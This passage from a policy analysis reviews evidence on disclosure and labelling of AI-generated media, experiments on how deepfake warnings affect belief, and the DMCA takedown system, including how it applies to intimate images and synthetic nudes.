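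### Disclosure in advertising

Advertisers know whether they used AI, so they could disclose it without detection technology, but in the US midterm campaign most did not. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, identified 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI up to 11 October 2026. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of them had no disclaimer or other disclosure. Spending on the videos exceeded $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 on AI-made ads in the 2024 campaigns.

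These figures do not measure how many campaigns broke the law. Some of the videos used AI only for stock footage, such as a handshake, and many viewers would not care. Others showed opponents saying things they had never said. An advertisement for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, delivering a fabricated monologue on God and gender. The overall rate does not show whether disclosure was more or less common in videos that fabricated an opponent's speech.

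The true share of AI-made ads without disclosure is probably higher than 70%. The Wesleyan Media Project found AI-made ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for visible signs of AI, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Ads with disclaimers are easy to find this way, but an undisclosed ad is counted only if somebody notices it. The group calls its total an undercount.

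Commercial advertisers seem to disclose even less. Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software, checked Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the software flagged 3,379 files, about one in eleven, as containing AI media, and that only two disclosed it. The company benefits from alarming results, and its detector must make some mistakes. At a false positive rate of 1%, for example, about 340 of the flags would be wrong. But the disclosure rate would still be below 0.1%, so the finding does not depend on a very accurate detector. Many of these ads may not have needed a label, though Resemble AI judged that 70% of the AI media was made to look real.

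### Real photographs with AI labels

Platforms also put AI labels on genuine photographs. This can happen when a photographer retouches a picture with software that records the use of an AI feature, and the platform takes that record to mean AI made the whole picture. In 2024 photographers complained that Meta was adding "Made with AI" to their photographs, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The new label is vaguer, so it is less likely to be false but tells viewers less.

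Classifiers that judge the content itself can wrongly label material made without AI. EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust* warns brands about inaccurate labels on videos with little or no AI content. Suppose 10% of uploads are synthetic, and a classifier catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of genuine uploads. Out of 1,000 uploads, it would label 80 correctly and 9 wrongly, so about one label in ten would be a mistake.

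The rate at which platforms wrongly label genuine content is unknown, because all the upload tests used AI-made files. *Drowning in AI Slop* offers limited evidence from five posts that carried a platform label although the researchers had classed them as unclear or as showing no signs of generation. The researchers infer that they missed some sophisticated fakes, but some of the posts may equally have been genuine videos with a wrong label.

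Uploaders often have no clear way to contest a wrong AI label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which studied the policies of 40 platforms in the spring of 2025, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo offered an appeal for human-made content mislabelled as AI. YouTube has since begun letting creators remove labels that come from its internal detection system, though not those based on more reliable signals such as Content Credentials. Someone who filmed a police beating can therefore remove a false label, but the maker of a deceptive video can just as easily remove a correct one if the video carries no such mark.

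### The platforms' own figures

Platforms have applied billions of AI labels, according to Indicator. That total doesn't show how well labelling works, because the platforms could have labelled 90% of AI content or only 9%. TikTok's announcements in July 2026 had a similar weakness. Tubefilter's *TikTok’s AI labels might not be effective* reports that the company removed 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of the year, but that figure measures enforcement against accounts, not labelling.

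*Drowning in AI Slop* found that users cannot filter the EU's public database of moderation decisions for labelling decisions by the four platforms, and that only Instagram and X seem to use its "synthetic media" category. Only Instagram's entries allowed a meaningful breakdown. Between January 2025 and September 2026, 9.31% of Instagram's decisions fell in that category, and nearly all of these removed the content or reduced its visibility. To make their labelling claims testable, platforms would need to publish how many uploads arrive with a readable mark, how many of those receive a visible label, and how many labels they withdraw after a complaint.

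## Experiments on what labels do to viewers

Even if platforms labelled every deepfake correctly, the benefit would depend on how viewers react. Viewers do need help spotting deepfakes. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which only 21.6% of participants picked the deepfake out of five videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

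In most studies of labels, researchers show the same content to randomly chosen groups, add a label for some groups, and compare the answers.

### Belief and sharing

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested labels in two experiments in late 2023, with 3,223 and 4,356 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Participants outside the control groups also saw a label in a small banner under the image. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

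The table gives the change in belief in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.23 means that about 59% of people who did not see the label believed the claim more than the average person who saw it did.

| What the label told viewers | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| AI generated the media | First | −0.14 |
| Someone altered, manipulated or fabricated the media | First | −0.27 |
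| Fact-checkers had reviewed the media ("False") | First | −0.23 |
| AI generated the image | Second | about −0.23 |
| The image could mislead people | Second | about −0.21 |
| AI generated the image, and it could mislead people | Second | −0.34 |

The two approximate figures follow from the average effects that Wittenberg and colleagues report. The combined label worked best, though its effect was smaller than the sum of the effects of its two parts.

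People's stated willingness to share the post was harder to change. The plain AI label had no significant effect on it in either experiment (−0.04 and −0.07), although the three labels that did not mention AI all reduced it in the first experiment. People may share a picture because they find it funny or striking, even if they know AI made it.

The EU's AI Act requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is "artificially generated or manipulated", and viewers may react differently to those two words. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites earlier research in which people took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" as signs of an intention to mislead, but took "AI Generated" only as a description of how the content was made. Deployers who want to keep as many viewers as possible will presumably choose "generated".

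Not every experiment finds an effect on belief. *It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments with political images. Labels led people to think humans had played a smaller part in making an image, but did not change how true they thought it was. The choice of images may explain the difference, because Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading ones.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested labels on text by showing 1,976 Americans 16 news headlines, some in human-written versions and others in ChatGPT-written versions. Half of the headlines were true. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points. Labelling false headlines as false lowered them by 9.33 points.

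A second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and the UK, looked for the reason. The label had no significant effect on participants who read that a journalist had written the article and AI had only polished it, or that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. It lowered ratings only when participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, or when they got no explanation. People seem to assume full automation when a label comes without an explanation, so photographers probably had good reason to object when Meta put "Made with AI" on their retouched pictures.

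### Persuasion

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on policy arguments. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote all the messages. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

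On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the data are compatible with a fall of up to 1.73 points or a rise of up to 1.96. A fall of 1.73 points would remove only about 18% of the persuasive effect. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief cannot explain the lack of a clear effect. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

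The design may have weakened the label's effect, because the word "expert" is flattering and 31% of the people who saw no label already assumed that AI was the author. Still, an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, so a label gives readers little reason to reject it. A video that appears to record a real event is different, because a truthful label removes its value as evidence.

Labels may also harm the people who use them honestly. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) describes a New York University experiment with ads for invented candidates. Participants saw the label required by Michigan, the one required by Florida, or none. If labels hurt candidates who disclose, as the headline suggests, campaigns have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Most of the AI-made videos in the 2026 midterm campaign carried no disclosure.

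### Influence after a warning

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether people disregard a filmed confession, as they should, when they know it is fake. In the first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, an invented local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third, with 223 people in the UK, an invented vegan influencer appeared to admit eating meat.

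Before watching the video, some participants read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, while others read a specific warning that this video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". For the second and third experiments, the table shows how many people then judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason. Those experiments also used real recordings of actors reading the same scripts.

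| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bribe confession | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real bribe confession | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Fake meat-eating confession | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Real meat-eating confession | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

When background noise hid the bribe confession, the figure was 10.4%. Participants also rated guilt on a scale from −3 to 3. Compared with the noisy version, the fake raised the average rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, so that warning removed about 63% of the fake's influence. Each of these groups had fewer than 50 people, so the true reduction could be quite different.

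Some people did not believe the warning, but that explains only part of the influence the video still had. In the first experiment, 52 people saw the warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake. More than half of them still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty.

A reasonable objection to this experiment is that the official was fictional, so participants may have treated the video as part of a story, much as a cinema audience accepts that a character is a murderer while knowing that an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out.

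*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with much larger samples, each of 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake video in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. Before the video, some saw a warning for at least five seconds that it "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was therefore likely to be false.

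The reported test statistics imply that this warning lowered guilt scores by about 0.76 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. But people who saw the warning still thought the politician was guiltier than people who had watched no video did. The warning and a voice-over saying that the witness had fraud convictions together removed only about half of the fake's effect. This study also used a fictional case, so the objection about storytelling still applies despite the larger sample.

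The effects are well above the 0.14 to 0.34 that Wittenberg and colleagues measured. The outcomes differ, so the comparison is rough, but presentation probably contributed to the gap too. The British warning appeared on its own before the video and told people not to trust the content. The American label was a small banner, and some participants said they had not noticed it at first. Platform labels are more like the banner, and some appear only in a post's description.

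Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep using a discredited accusation because rejecting it leaves a gap in their account of events. Viewers who reject the fake, for example, no longer have a name for the driver of the car. If they are right, a label might work better on the mayoral candidate's faked withdrawal, because she can fill the gap herself by announcing that she is still running.

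The candidate's reputation may be harder to repair than the factual error. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not undo the damage to the politicians' reputations. The bad feeling had largely faded within a week, which would help an ordinary victim, but the candidate has only three days before the vote.

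These results also lower the earlier estimate that a label can prevent at most *p × b* of the harm, where *p* is the share of viewers it convinces and *b* is the share of harm that depends on belief. That estimate assumed that convinced viewers ignore the fake completely. In the second bribe experiment, the fake kept about 30% of its original influence on people who accepted a warning. At that rate, a label that convinces half the viewers of a fake with a *b* of 0.9 would prevent up to 32% of the harm instead of 45%.

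### Unlabelled fakes and true content

When some fakes carry a label, viewers may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is genuine. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect, a term from research on fact-checking.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether labelling some images makes people more likely to believe unlabelled ones. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve Instagram-style posts each, six of them AI-generated or AI-altered, and asked whether the events shown had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in unlabelled ones by about a fifth as much.

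That side effect is small for any one image, but unlabelled fakes can far outnumber labelled ones. In August 2026, auditors found that platforms labelled 33% of deepfakes on risk-related topics. At that rate, based on the German figures, the extra belief in the unlabelled 67% would cancel about two-fifths of the benefit from the labels. If platforms labelled less than about 17%, labelling would make the fakes more believable on average.

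This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the side effect stays the same size however rarely people see a label. It also leaves out the credibility that genuine photographs may gain when they carry no label. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either experiment, though they could easily have missed one as small as the German result. Any such gain would also help people who remove marks from synthetic images or use tools that never add them.

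Labels can also reduce belief in things that are true. In the headline experiments, true stories lost about as much credibility as false ones, and human-written headlines mistakenly labelled as AI also lost credibility. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which labels made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with AI images and more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made ones. The Debrief reports on an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label on science posts raised the credibility of misinformation and lowered trust in correct information. This last result is surprising, and it would be unwise to base policy on it before other researchers replicate it.

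There is less evidence that labels damage trust in general. Altay and Gilardi found no change in trust in news or journalists. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) concludes that labels have limited effects on people's interest in the information, support for the argument and worry about misinformation.

Lawmakers therefore have to choose between labelling content's origin and labelling its accuracy. Origin labels are easier to apply because nobody has to decide whether the content is true, but they make people doubt honest and deceptive material alike. A label such as "False" or "Misleading" targets the deception, but somebody has to judge the claim. Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false AI content as false. A platform can do that voluntarily, but a law requiring it would raise harder free-speech questions than a law requiring origin labels.

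### The liar's dividend

People may also use the existence of deepfakes to escape blame for things they really did. For example, a politician might keep support by calling a genuine recording fake. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured this dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read about or watched one of four real political scandals. Some then read a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents.

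When politicians used the lie against written reports, it raised their support by 0.17 standard deviations in the first version and 0.21 in the second, averaged across the experiments. In one experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. The lie also worked better than an apology or silence. It worked at least as well as a simple denial, so some of the gain may come from the denial itself rather than from people's fear of fakes.

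Calling a real video fake mostly failed to help the politician. Only one of four tests, in which the politician blamed opponents just after the November 2022 elections, showed a significant gain (0.14 standard deviations). The video tests date from 2021 and 2022, and between them the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Video generators have since become far more convincing, and a politician who makes the same claim today may find a more receptive audience.

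A mistaken or forged label would help such a politician, because the doubt would seem to come from someone else. In the bribe experiment, a false deepfake warning on the real confession cut the share of people who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%. A police force could similarly benefit from a false label on footage of a beating, though the footage would still persuade many people.

### Labels on sexual deepfakes

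There is less reason to think that labels reduce harm when the image is sexual. Kugler and Pace found that a label did not make sexual deepfakes seem less wrongful. In their follow-up study, people judged sexual deepfakes as harmful as genuine intimate images shared without consent, and thought that making and spreading the deepfake was slightly more blameworthy. If the harm came mainly from viewers believing that the scene happened, people should have judged the genuine image to be worse.

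The label did help with non-sexual deepfakes. These also seemed substantially less wrongful when the act shown was not inherently defamatory, as taking illegal drugs is. This fits the idea that people object to non-sexual fakes mainly because of what others might believe.

The harm to the depicted person is harder to measure. Researchers could hardly circulate fake nudes of real people with and without labels and compare the damage. They could, however, interview people whose images have already circulated both with and without an "AI-generated" caption. Participants in the Bangladeshi study described communities that blame women for images known to be fake, so such captions may often make little difference.

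Experiments on other material make it doubtful that a label would protect the pupil whose classmate made a fake nude of her. The plain AI label barely changed people's willingness to share misleading images, and sharing causes much of the harm to her. In the first bribe experiment, people who had read the specific warning still rated the official as less suitable for public office than did people who had not heard his confession. Her classmates may also think less of her even if they know the picture is fake. None of these studies used sexual images, though. A label that also warned of the legal penalties for sharing might affect the other pupils more than one that only mentioned AI.

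### What labels can achieve

A clear label can help a lot against fakes that work by deceiving people. In the second and third confession experiments, the specific warning reduced the share of people who relied on the fake by 39 and 32 percentage points. If 10,000 voters watched the false withdrawal video, and a real platform's label were only a quarter as effective as the better of those two results, about 1,000 fewer people would accept the story, which could decide a local election.

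Labels may also help most where a fake is most dangerous, which is when it shows someone viewers trust. In the second hit-and-run experiment, one group heard that the deepfake witness was a respected local doctor, and another heard that she was a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning lowered guilt scores in both groups, but by much more in the group told she was a doctor.

Labels are also popular. The Dais' *Human or AI* cites a 2024 survey in which 82% of Canadian residents wanted platforms to label synthetic media and deepfakes. Government Technology reports that 84% of people in a Boston University survey supported labels and watermarks on AI content. Popularity is not evidence that labels work, but people who want to know where a picture came from have an interest in being told, even if the answer does not change their minds.

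All the effect sizes above come from online surveys, where people see one or a few items and know they are taking part in research. On a phone, people may scroll past a label without reading it, or grow used to labels after seeing hundreds. Wittenberg and colleagues call for tests in more realistic settings and studies that follow people over time. A platform could run such a test by randomly varying the wording and position of its labels and counting how often people share the posts.

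Platforms could also show a warning on a separate screen before a deceptive video plays, which worked in the laboratory. They would have to reserve this for content that is likely to mislead, because it would be excessive for an advertisement with an artificial background. Journalists could still examine the video, and voters could still argue about it.

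## The record of copyright takedown under the DMCA

A platform that removes a fake must decide whether the complaint is justified, though it doesn't have to persuade viewers of anything. American platforms have made such decisions about copyright for more than 25 years under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which lets copyright owners ask a platform to remove material without first going to court. The TAKE IT DOWN Act shares some of the DMCA's features, including the signed notice and the protection for platforms that remove material in good faith.

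### The procedure in section 512

The takedown rules in section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code offer a "safe harbour" under which a company that hosts its users' posts owes no damages for their copyright infringements if it meets certain conditions. The rules do not technically oblige anyone to remove anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes the safe harbour as a "grand bargain" between the creative industries and internet companies.

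To qualify, a host must name an agent to receive notices. It must not know about the infringement, or must act quickly once it does, and it must not profit directly from infringement that it is able to control. A dispute can then go through five steps:

1. The copyright owner, or someone authorised to act for the owner, sends a signed notice. It identifies the work and the infringing copy, gives contact details, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender also states that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that they have authority to act for the owner.
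2. The host removes the material "expeditiously".
3. The host promptly tells the uploader.
4. The uploader can send a counter-notice, which must include a name, address and telephone number. The uploader swears, under penalty of perjury, to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, and accepts that the complainant can sue in a federal court.
5. The host forwards the counter-notice to the complainant. It restores the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant files a lawsuit first.

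The host must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice is liable for the damages and legal fees that result.

These rules give a host stronger reasons to remove material than to restore it. A host that refuses a valid notice can lose its safe harbour, but it loses almost nothing by removing one more video. The Act does not define "expeditiously" in hours, so a cautious host will act sooner than a court might require. A host can disregard a badly incomplete notice. But if the notice identifies the work and the copy and gives contact details, the host has to help the sender correct the remaining faults, and removing the material may be easier.

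A host that follows the counter-notice procedure is protected from claims by the uploader. Most platforms gain little from this, because their terms of service already let them remove almost anything.

The sender of a notice and the uploader who contests it also take different risks. A sender commits perjury by lying about having authority from the owner, but not by being wrong about the infringement. The uploader has to swear to a belief that the removal was a mistake, and send a home address to an opponent who may sue. The penalty for misrepresentation covers only people who "knowingly" mislead, so a careless sender faces little risk of it.

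The waiting period alone can decide a dispute. Suppose the mayoral candidate were running in an American city, and a critic posted a satire containing a few seconds of her campaign film. Her campaign then sent a copyright notice three days before the vote. Even if the critic replied within the hour and was clearly right, the host would have a legal reason to keep the satire offline for at least ten business days, by which time the election would be over.

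Under the repeat-infringer rule, each notice can count towards the loss of a whole account, so someone with hundreds of lawful videos may give up one of them rather than risk the rest. Under the Act, the safe harbour expressly does not depend on monitoring, so a host has little reason to look for further copies, and the owner has to send a new notice each time one appears. Large copyright owners responded by automating their notices.

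### Errors in automated notices

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) draws on detailed surveys and interviews with more than three dozen respondents, including hosts and copyright owners, to describe how the system worked in practice. Many hosts still received few notices and had a person read each one. Others received so many that they had automated much of the process. The title of WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016) refers to these two groups. Hosts in both groups said that counter-notices were rare.

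Researchers examined about 1,800 takedown requests from the 108 million that Google Search received during six months of 2013, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*. They judged 28% questionable. In about one request in 25, the targeted page clearly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* lists other faults, including requests about defunct sites, requests in the wrong format, and possible fair use, the American exception for uses such as criticism and parody.

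For a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 28% is about two percentage points. If the same rate held for all 108 million requests, about 30 million were questionable.

A post on a University of Akron blog argued that the study was narrow and misleading, overstated its findings and proposed only reforms that disfavoured copyright owners. The criticism has some force, because a "questionable" request is not necessarily wrong. A request to delist a page that no longer exists wastes time but suppresses no speech. The 28% figure is better read as the share of requests that a person should have reviewed before Google acted. The one in 25 figure is closer to a false positive rate, though it leaves out requests against lawful uses of works that the sender did own.

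Urban and colleagues also found problems in notices from individuals and small businesses. According to Copyright Evidence's summary of a later article, the problems with automated notices were mostly in identifying the work, while notices from smaller senders more often rested on a weak legal claim. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders were worse on average, but that automation had increased the volume of notices so much that meaningful human review was difficult or impossible.

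The rarity of counter-notices is poor evidence that removals were correct. The law does not require Google to tell a website's owner when it removes a link from search results, so many people who might object never learn of the removal.

Google Search received 250,000 takedown requests a year fifteen years ago and more than 5 billion in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. That is about 160 every second. Many of the requests were for pages that Google had never listed.

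A platform that receives fewer notices can consider each one more carefully. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, processed 2,661 ordinary takedown notices in 2025, about seven a day. It also received 645 claims that a project helped people bypass copy protection. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* reports that lawyers and engineers review these claims carefully, and that GitHub leaves the project up if they cannot tell whether a claim is valid. The safe harbour encourages the opposite, and TorrentFreak describes the review process as quite costly for the company.

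The US Copyright Office reviewed section 512 in 2020 and concluded that the balance Congress intended had tilted against copyright owners. It suggested adjusting rules such as those on knowledge and repeat infringers. Digital rights groups objected that the review treated the law as a deal between two industries and gave too little weight to ordinary users. Both complaints can be justified, because it is a fault in the system when an owner has to send thousands of notices about the same film, and also when a critic loses a lawful video for two weeks.

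### From notices to automatic matching

YouTube launched Content ID in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion. An approved copyright owner uploads a reference file, such as a song, and states which rights it owns and in which countries. YouTube computes a fingerprint of the file and compares it with every upload. When an upload matches, the system applies the owner's chosen rule: block the video, track its audience, or "monetise" it, meaning the owner receives the advertising revenue.

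Content ID can recognise an edited recording and sometimes a new performance of the same melody. Because the reference file remains in the database, the system also works as a stay-down measure, which American law does not require. In the EU, Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive makes large video and music platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they make best efforts to obtain licences and to block works that owners have identified.

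TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives figures from YouTube's latest transparency report. The table compares Content ID with the public web form, which any copyright owner can use to send an ordinary notice. The number of web form removals is calculated from the 267,000 counter-notices and the 9.9% rate.

| In 2025 | Content ID | Public web form |
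|---|---|---|
| Owners who used it | 4,454, all approved by YouTube | 295,531 |
| Volume | 2.5 billion claims | About 2.7 million removals |
| Share that uploaders contested | 0.51% | 9.9% |
| Probable false claims of ownership | Less than a tenth of the web form's rate, for all YouTube's other tools together | Over 6% of requests |

Uploaders won 67% of their Content ID disputes, or about 8.7 million, which is one in every 290 claims. Not every win proves an error, because an owner who fails to answer within 30 days loses by default. But the figure also leaves out mistakes that nobody disputed. The EFF, a digital rights group, argues that creators feel pressure not to dispute claims and fear losing their channels if they do. If uploaders disputed only one in ten mistaken claims, the real error rate would be about 3.5%, or nearly 90 million claims a year.

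Almost none of these claims reach court, so in practice YouTube and the copyright owners decide what the law means. In 2025, only 10,698 claims reached the stage at which the owner had to sue or let the video return, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

Wrong copyright claims on YouTube probably have more to do with ownership records than with matching. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode. They judged the technology advanced but raised concerns about the institutional arrangements around it. YouTube's Content ID system relies on owners' statements about their rights and does not check when a copyright expires, so a perfect match can still produce a wrong claim.

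YouTube restricts access to Content ID partly because one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, as TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* explains. The open web form attracts more abuse. Google's *Transparency Report* gives the examples of a person who falsely claims to be a celebrity and a creator who tries to remove a competitor's video. But small copyright owners complained to the Copyright Office that Content ID shut them out. People without access can now ask YouTube to prevent future uploads of the same content when they send an ordinary removal request through its Studio software, according to YouTube's *Submit a copyright removal request*.

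### A safe harbour after *Cox v. Sony*

A safe harbour gives a company a reason to remove material only if the company would otherwise risk paying damages. On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court greatly reduced that risk in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

Sony and other music companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who shared music illegally. They argued that Cox kept known repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while disconnecting customers who did not pay. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026).

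The Supreme Court rejected the claim that Cox was liable for contributing to its customers' infringement. It held that a company is liable in this way only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the company actively encouraged infringement, as some file-sharing firms did when they marketed their software for piracy, or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. A company is not liable merely because it continues to serve particular customers it knows are infringing.

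All nine justices agreed on the result but disagreed about its effect on the DMCA. Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin* cites a concurring opinion that warned Cox was now free to abandon its policy of responding to infringement. Cox's lawyer had agreed at the hearing that the safe harbour would not "do anything at all" in future. The majority answered that the DMCA only creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable.

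The effect on platforms that host content is less certain. A host that profits directly from infringement it can control may still face a claim for vicarious liability, which has different requirements. Large platforms also operate in the EU, where Article 17 applies, and many have contracts with the music and film industries. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most providers will keep following the DMCA for the extra protection. GitHub welcomed the ruling, and TorrentFreak expects GitHub to side with developers somewhat more often but not to change its takedown policy fundamentally.

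The ruling may therefore improve decisions at a company like GitHub, which can now reject a doubtful notice at less risk. The risk that valid notices will be ignored is greater at small sites with no licences, European business or reputation to protect, because they may have complied only for fear of a lawsuit. The TAKE IT DOWN Act avoids this problem by penalising the refusal itself.

### Copyright notices for intimate images

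People in intimate images turned to copyright because American law gave them few other ways to get the images removed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what users post, but not from intellectual property claims, so a copyright notice was one of the few removal requests that a platform had a legal reason to act on. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) describes an experiment in which X acted on all the copyright notices that researchers sent about nude images.

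Copyright belongs to the author of a picture, not to the person in it. Without My Consent's *Take Down*, a guide for victims, explains that the author is usually whoever took the photo. A woman can send a takedown notice about a selfie, but generally not about a picture her former partner took or a video someone secretly recorded.

If a woman shown in an image sends a takedown notice without owning the copyright, she has to state under penalty of perjury that she is authorized to act for the owner, who may be the man who posted it. If he is, he can truthfully send a counter-notice, a procedure that protects authors from false claims but here protects an abuser. To stay protected from his claims over the removal, the platform then has to restore the image within 14 business days unless she sues him, and she has no copyright to sue over.

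Even a valid notice can expose its sender. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, note that it must include the sender's legal name, address and contact details, which go to the person who posted the image. A notice can also draw attention to the image and lead people to upload it elsewhere. YouTube suggests that people with privacy concerns have a representative, such as a lawyer, submit the request. This keeps the victim's address private, but many victims cannot afford it.

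Qiwei and colleagues also measured how well these notices worked. They used more than 54,000 notices about intimate images, covering over 85 million web addresses, from Lumen, an archive at Harvard University. Some came from performers whose commercial material others had copied, and far fewer concerned private images. For a recent set of notices, a program checked daily whether each page was still online and whether Google still listed it.

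In the private cases, Google removed more than half of the pages from its search results within 48 hours. Qiwei and colleagues found that only 5.39% of the pages disappeared from the websites themselves in that time, and that the median page took more than 45 days.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the websites, because some may never have received a notice. Lumen's copies came mainly from Google, and the researchers could not see whether the sender had also written to the site that hosted the image. But many people write to Google only after a site has ignored them, and in those cases the true delay was longer than the measured one.

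The sites that people reported most often for private images were small. In the first version of the study, 13 sites were among the worst both by number of complaints and by number of pages. Twelve of them were outside the 2,500 most visited sites in the country, though even the least visited had 1.6 million visitors a month. Ten had a page for copyright removal requests, but having one is weak evidence that a site acts on the requests it receives. Some sites are also outside the United States, where the threat of an American lawsuit has little effect. Removing a page from Google's results makes an image much harder to find by searching for a name, but people who already know the site can still see it.

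Copyright is even less suited to deepfakes. The pupil whose classmate made a fake nude of her owns no copyright in the output. He started from a yearbook photograph, whose rights probably belong to the photographer or the school. That owner might be able to argue that the fake is an unauthorised adaptation, but the pupil would have to persuade them to act. If the boy had used a selfie she took, she could make the argument herself. If he had used a model trained on many pictures of her, the result might not resemble any single photograph closely enough for anyone to make that argument.

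### Which lessons apply to synthetic media

Lawmakers can expect false notices under any removal law that is open to everyone. The 6% rate on YouTube's web form concerns ownership, so it does not predict how many people will lie about consent, but rivals and impostors have similar reasons to do so. Screening out bad senders in advance, as Content ID does, would work poorly for intimate images, because the pupil needs to send her first and perhaps only notice that evening and cannot spend weeks on an application as a record company can.

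The rarity of counter-notices also suggests that a right to object does little if using it is frightening or expensive. Uploaders should not have to give complainants their home address to object, and when the dispute is over intimate images, it is just as important that complainants not have to give theirs to uploaders. A platform could keep both sides' details private and have an employee or an outside body consider the dispute.

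The right length for the waiting period depends on the material. Qiwei and colleagues suggest hiding a reported intimate image until the platform has reviewed the claim. If the claim is wrong, an adult who consented to the image loses some days of publicity. That can mean lost income for a performer, but the harm is usually reversible. Satire posted just before an election would lose most of its value if it were hidden for as long.

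Automatic matching is harder to apply to fake nudes than to copyrighted songs. A song's owner can deposit a reference file before anyone copies it, but there is no fake nude to deposit until someone generates it, and the person depicted may learn of it only after it has spread. A platform can fingerprint the first reported image and block copies, but whoever made it can generate a new one that doesn't match. Using the depicted person's face as the reference would catch more fakes, but it would also flag genuine photos of them and require the platform to run facial recognition on everyone else.

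A copyright owner can often support a claim with a registration, a contract or an original file. Consent to an intimate image rarely leaves such a record, and a person may have agreed to the photograph but not to its publication. A newly generated image has no original to produce. A platform must therefore either take the complainant's word or ask for proof she may be unable to give.

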